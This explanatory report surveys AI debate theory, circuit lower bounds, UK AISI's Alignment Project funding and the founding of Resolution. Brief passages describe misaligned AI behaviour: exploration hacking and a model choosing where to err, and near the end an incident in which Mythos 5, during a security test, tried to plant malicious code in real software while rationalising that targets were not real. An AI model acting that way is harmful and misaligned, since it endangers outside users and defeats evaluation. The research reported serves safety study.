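Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better than random checks if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can question but not look inside. This holds even for a checker that sees the whole tree of subclaims, has an honest Bob's help and can talk to Alice as much as it likes. To be right with probability 1 − δ, this checker must consult at least (1 − 2δ)ρ<sup>d</sup> human judgements. If every vote in the three-level example splits 66 to 33 one way or the other, that means at least 58 judgements for 99% reliability, compared with the 293 runs above.

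The proof uses the weights w<sub>B</sub> to hide errors, spreading them so thinly that each claim at the bottom of the tree is wrong in at most one of every ρ<sup>d</sup> cases, although the conclusion at the top is always wrong. A checker who looks at m claims therefore sees an error with probability at most m/ρ<sup>d</sup>. The argument requires the claims at the bottom to be distinct, because otherwise looking at one would check several.

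The lower bound counts every judgement Bob consults as well as those the human makes at the end. It is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, which needs the human to check only one step, because Bob may have to work through all q<sup>d</sup> steps to find the one to point at.

Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires giving up the black-box assumption, which all earlier theory on debate shares. There is a famous precedent in classical interactive proofs, where a verifier who can inspect the formula itself, and not just ask for its values, can check answers to every problem in PSPACE. The equivalent for a person would be reading the code behind human judgement, which Li and colleagues find implausible. They mention a less drastic option from *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), in which Liyan Chen, Kalai and Xi obtain efficient proofs by assuming that the judgements have a particular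 algebraic structure. It is hard to see why human opinions would have that structure.

Another possibility is to use Bob's own ability to assess claims. A language model trained on human writing can often predict what a person would say about a claim, or detect that a claim is weak, without asking anyone. The lower bound assumes Bob can't do this, so it doesn't rule out a well-trained Bob doing better than random checks on ordinary questions. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could provably make use of this ability.

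### How much the judge has to read

In the February 2026 paper with Newman and Szegedy, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how many bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. They call this minimum the problem's debate query complexity. It counts bits read from both the question and the debaters' statements, but the debate itself can be any length.

They describe the problem as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If she has cheated, at least one output doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob writes down the number of one such gate. The judge reads that number and Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs, then checks whether they fit. In a circuit of s gates, a gate's number takes log<sub>2</sub> s bits, so the judge reads log<sub>2</sub> s + 3 bits. For a million gates, that is 23 bits out of a transcript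 of more than a million.

In a simpler method, the debaters take turns choosing each step of a path from the final gate back to a single bit of the question. The judge reads one bit per layer of the circuit, plus the bit at the end of the path. This works well for shallow circuits, but for a million gates in a thousand layers the judge must read 1,001 bits instead of 23.

The main theorem applies the same trick to the judge. The 2018 result on debate was that all-powerful debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE before a judge who runs in polynomial time. That judge's reasoning is a computation, so Alice can write it out as well, and the judge only has to check the step Bob disputes. For a question of n bits, the number of bits the judge must read grows in proportion to log n. The converse also holds. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those already read, has at most 2<sup>ℓ</sup>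 places to look. When ℓ is proportional to log n, that number is polynomial, so a table of polynomial size can describe everything the judge might do. The problems that a judge can decide by reading on the order of log n bits are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a hint of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the question.

No judge can do much better than this. If the answer can depend on every bit of the question, the judge needs at least log<sub>2</sub> n bits to be able to reach them all. Letting the judge choose at random and make mistakes up to a third of the time saves at most about three bits.

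Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that for a question of a million bits, the judge needs only around 20 queries "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem being decided." Their theorem doesn't support that figure. Twenty is log<sub>2</sub> of a million, the minimum for a question in which every bit matters. The number the theorem guarantees depends on the size of the circuit that describes the judge. If n is the length of the question in bits, the judge reads 23 bits with a circuit of n gates, 43 with n<sup>2</sup> and 63 with n<sup>3</sup>. Harder problems may need larger circuits, and no single constant covers all of PSPACE. The remark exaggerates the result, but it is right that the judge needs to read very little of the question.

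A bigger obstacle to using the result is the assumption that the debaters are all-powerful, which means Bob can always find the faulty gate and obfuscated arguments can't arise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. They also assume that everyone knows the circuit describing the judge, whereas the October lower bound applies when nobody can look inside the judge. This is one reason the two papers can reach such different conclusions about how much work the judge must do. The number of bits is also an imperfect measure of human time. About 20 of the 23 bits are the address of a gate, which software could look up, and the remaining check takes a moment. But a human may need an hour to decide whether one step of a real argument is sound, even though the answer is a single bit.

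### A link to circuit lower bounds

A small circuit for a problem leaves the judge little to read, so proving that the judge must read a lot would also prove that no small circuit exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that if some problem in NP requires the judge to read log<sub>2</sub> n + 6 bits, every circuit for it has at least 8n gates. Proving such a requirement would be a breakthrough. Almost all functions require enormous circuits, but the best lower bound proved for a specific problem in NP is only about 5n gates, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who cite a 2002 paper by Iwama and Morizumi.

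Whether that is still the record depends on which gates the circuit may use. According to *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026), the best lower bound is about 5n for circuits without XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ. This covers the AND/OR circuits in the debate paper, so the old figure holds there. Circuits that may use every kind of two-input gate can be smaller, and lower bounds for them are harder to prove. The record for these circuits was 3.1n for several years, until 2026. In October, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) credited Mishra and Santhanam with roughly 3.5n. In November, *A $(17/7-o(1))n$ Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) cited a paper by the same two with a bound of 4n − O(log n) in its title. All of these bounds are well below 8n.

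The margin is smaller than it looks, though, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat circuit sizes as powers of two to avoid rounding. For a question of n = 1 million bits, log<sub>2</sub> n + 6 rounds up to 26. If 26 bits were needed, their argument would rule out circuits of up to 4.19 million gates, or about 4.2n. A 27th bit would be needed to raise that limit above 8n.

A new approach would help because gate elimination, the standard technique for proving such bounds, seems close to its limit. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) notes that one formal version of the technique can't prove bounds above 5n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that counting the bits a judge reads will be easier than counting gates, but they acknowledge that the same barriers may apply.

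## How the team recruited academics, and who left

In May 2025, shortly before the first prover-estimator preprint, the UK AISI alignment team published a research agenda that explains why it wanted help from other fields. Alignment problems depend on one another in ways that are hard to see, so researchers tend to choose the ones that are mathematically appealing or easy to test and neglect others that a whole approach may depend on.

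The team's approach was to sketch the full safety case a developer would one day have to make for a proposal such as debate, leaving gaps where evidence is missing. It would restate those gaps as problems in established fields, then find and fund experts in those fields who weren't working on alignment.

The sketch for debate rests on four claims: (1) training has taught the models to play the debate game well, (2) the game rewards correct answers if the models play it well, (3) the models will behave in much the same way after release, and (4) being right most of the time is safe enough. The prover-estimator theorem mainly concerns the second claim. The first needs learning theory, because a model might avoid trying its best answers so that training can't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. The fourth is difficult to establish because a capable model might choose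 where to make its few errors.

Dividing the argument this way also lets people work separately. One hole in the argument is "eliciting bad contexts", which means finding the situations in which a model would misbehave. Researchers who study how models work internally can work on that problem while debate theorists assume it will be solved. The team thought the known problems could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists.

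### Two of the published problems

The UK AI Security Institute's published list of complexity-theory problems includes the question of whether stability is the right condition for prover-estimator debate, or whether there is a better definition. The conditional probabilities in the original definition appear on the list only as a source of extra computation. Chen, Li and Xun's correction later replaced them. The three settled a question on the list, though there is no evidence that they worked from it.

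One of the problems in UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* starts from a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. He proved that an employer who doesn't know everything an agent could do, and wants the highest payoff in the worst case, does best with a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output. Suppose the share is half, and the employer knows of one action that produces 100 and costs the agent 10 in effort. That action leaves the agent with 40. He will choose a different action only if it leaves him with at least 40, so it must produce at least 80, and the employer's half is then at least 40.

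The proof assumes that no action can do the employer serious harm. Suppose the agent could take a free gamble, with even odds of producing 200 or losing 1,000, and that he doesn't share in losses. He takes it because he makes 50 on average, while the employer loses an average of 450. An AI with unknown abilities may have options like this one. UK AISI asks what arrangement would be best when anything that makes harm less likely also makes the AI less useful.

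Some fields have much longer lists than others. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* explains that the difference mostly reflects what the team and its collaborators had already worked on and doesn't indicate which fields matter more. An academic reading the lists would still have found far more to do on debate than on many other approaches.

### The Alignment Project

The money came from the Alignment Project, a fund AISI launched on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists backers including Canada's AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. The fund was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy,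 the largest philanthropic funder, had given to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

Two of the seven advisers, Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser of UC Berkeley and Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, are theorists of the kind the team hoped to recruit. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University work on machine learning. The others are Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research, Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and the psychologist Marcelo Mattar of New York University. In statements on the UK AISI fund's website, Goldwasser and Lincoln both support seeking provable guarantees of alignment. Their statements share several phrases, so they carry less weight than two independent endorsements would.

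AISI announced the first awards in February 2026, by which time total funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 succeeded. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

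Grants from UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The programme also offers computing resources and regular contact with an alignment team researcher, who can help shape a project and discuss ideas during the work. AISI puts the total awarded at over £27 million, or about £450,000 per project, while Resolution's founders later called the programme a £30 million fund.

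The announcement describes three of the projects:

- **Mechanism and information design.** Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI. They ask what trade-offs arise when an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time, and whether designers could influence its behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets.
- **Predictable training.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training. With current optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on. The behaviour of theirs should follow a known probability distribution, and they want to find out whether this lets them steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions.
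- **Scientist AI.** LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Training is meant to give the checker as little agency as possible, so that it has less scope for hidden aims.

The grant to Bergemann and Morris is the clearest success for the recruiting method. AISI cites their earlier work in its economics list as the kind of theory that alignment could use, and the fund then persuaded them to work on alignment themselves. The LawZero grant differs because Bengio already worked on AI safety and advised the fund. AISI doesn't explain in its announcement how it handled the overlap between his advisory role and the grant.

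None of the three projects is in complexity theory. The announcement mentions mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the winners' fields but doesn't give the number of grants that went to complexity theorists or game theorists.

Results have started to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) acknowledges grants from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It reports experiments on midtraining, a stage between a model's first training on general text and its later fine-tuning, so it is not the kind of theory that the complexity and economics lists call for.

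The applications and awards show that many researchers, some eminent in other fields, will work on alignment if someone offers them money and well-defined problems. They don't show how many would have done so anyway, or whether the work makes AI safer. Showing that it does would require a developer to adopt one of the resulting methods, or someone to demonstrate that one works on advanced models. Either would be surprising less than ten months after the awards.

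### The case for outsiders

In October 2025, AISI and FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, held an Alignment Conference in London as part of the same effort. That August, Irving had invited users of the proof checker Lean through their online forum (*UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, 2025). He wanted more specialists in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification, including people who had never worked on safety. Lean users could help by verifying the software that AI safety relies on and by turning mathematical results about safety into machine-checked proofs.

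Irving, then AISI's Chief Scientist, made the general case in his keynote, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. He estimated that people had put only a few thousand person-years into alignment, mostly into a handful of approaches. In theoretical computer science, a single idea has sometimes made a seemingly hopeless problem easy. Public-key cryptography, for example, grew out of the realisation that some operations are easy to perform and hard to reverse. Irving thought researchers might be more likely to find such an idea in alignment than in a mature field, because they have tried so few approaches. A new idea would also be useful if it led to a proof that a popular approach will never work.

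But all his examples are successes, and the same discipline has problems that specialists have failed to solve for decades, such as proving the circuit lower bounds that Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope to reach through debate. His stronger point is that people have tried few approaches, which justifies looking more widely even if a breakthrough isn't guaranteed.

How much theory can contribute may also depend on which of two possible worlds described by Irving we are in. In "Adversaria", a capable AI will find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so a method has to withstand the worst case, and proofs about worst-case behaviour matter more. In "Basinland", further training tends to correct a model that starts out roughly right, and several partial solutions can add up to a good one. Irving said that nobody knows which world we are in, and that there was a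 real chance none of the fund's bets would work. Even then, evidence that alignment is fundamentally hard could inform policy and decisions about releasing AI.

A reader of the team's 2025 agenda raised a more basic objection. He didn't expect debate to work, although he was glad that it had led the team to more widely useful problems. He doubted that researchers could always formalise a concept first and apply it afterwards. He thought this might work for small concepts, but that others grow until they contain the whole alignment problem. His example was "systematic human error", because almost any error is systematic given a detailed enough model of people. He thought researchers would have to study how to build up such concepts gradually, or take them from other systems that have learned them.

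The team replied that a protocol might not need a complete theory of human error. It could assume that people are wrong about an unknown fraction ε of questions, check whether errors in the worst possible places would reverse the answer, and report uncertainty if they would. The team accepted that this is still a big assumption about people. But it gives theorists something definite to work on, and it resembles the stability condition.

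In his keynote, Irving also anticipated the criticism that theorists may prove things about a tidy model that has little to do with how companies train AI. A complexity theorist's model may capture which problems are tractable without explaining why training succeeds as often as it does. A learning theorist may study an ideal form of inference that real training only approximates. Irving compared such models to the physicist's spherical cow, which is useful because it isolates one feature, provided someone then checks whether the conclusion holds in practice. He said the Alignment Project was meant partly to bring academic ideas into AI companies and test whether they work there. He added that a real obstacle in theory must also exist somewhere in practice.

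This is a reasonable standard, but debate hasn't met it yet. Neither debater learned much in Guan and Hou's test. Irving and the other founders of Resolution later made much the same criticism of their own field. In its announcement post, Resolution says that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train frontier models, and that a method like debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them.

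### The move to Resolution

In June 2026, four months after the awards, several of the people behind the programme left AISI. Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts co-founded Resolution, which launched as Sequent, and more of the alignment team's researchers joined them. The other founders came from Timaeus, a research group that uses singular learning theory, which draws on algebraic geometry, to study how neural networks learn. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment.

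In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving says he left to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would continue to advise the institute. He calls AISI his favourite job so far and invites experienced researchers to apply for his position.

But the founders' case for a new organisation departs from the team's earlier plan. In 2025 the team had described most of its problems as modular, so that researchers in different places could solve them separately. Resolution argues that ideas from different areas need to mix constantly, preferably in one building. If groups exchange results only every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will get few chances to build on each other's work. A large organisation can also afford the computing power to automate much of its research and the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their best models. The founders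 aim to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

They still see a role for academics and small nonprofits, but they concede that Resolution may make experienced researchers scarcer elsewhere. They also do not plan to take on people who need much mentoring. The Alignment Project could offer a newcomer regular conversations with an AISI researcher, and Resolution is not set up to replace that.

Resolution at first hoped to raise $100–150 million. Coefficient Giving granted it $160 million, of which $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Resolution says the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. By Transformer's count, the total is more than 13 times what Coefficient Giving spent on all technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. It is also several times the size of the Alignment Project. A small part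 of the money is for grants to other researchers.

### AISI since the departures

The Alignment Project has not held the second round promised for summer 2026 in both February announcements. UK AISI has since said, without giving a reason, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The departures are an obvious possible cause, because the fund relied on the alignment team to advise applicants and grant holders, but the timing alone doesn't prove that they were.

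AISI also has new leaders. In August, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete, a longtime government adviser on AI, had become director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer. Burnikell had previously set research strategy as deputy director of AISI's Research Unit, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. UKTN also described DSIT, AISI's parent department, as scrapped, but AISI's website still listed the institute as part of DSIT on 30 November, when de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) sent their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

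It is less clear who runs alignment research or the fund. UK AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, lists Irving as "Former Chief Scientist" and names no successor. In 2026, AISI published an advertisement, *Chief Research Officer*, for someone to lead the institute jointly with the director and shape its technical strategy, which is a broader job than leading the alignment team.

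The team still exists. In October, UK AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* listed Alignment separately from the Red Team, with one vacancy. The role was to lead work on modelling and reducing the risks of AI agents, which is quite different from proving theorems about debate.

AISI's most prominent alignment research since the departures is also experimental, and comes at least partly from the Red Team. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident that July in which Anthropic's Mythos 5, during an AISI cybersecurity test, tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people outside the test. In simulated replications, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets weren't real. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking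 would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but Mythos 5 had the most pronounced problem. Two of the six researchers, Alexandra Souly and Robert Kirk, belong to the Red Team's Alignment sub-team, and Kirk is its acting lead, according to MATS's mentoring page *UK AISI Alignment Red Team*.
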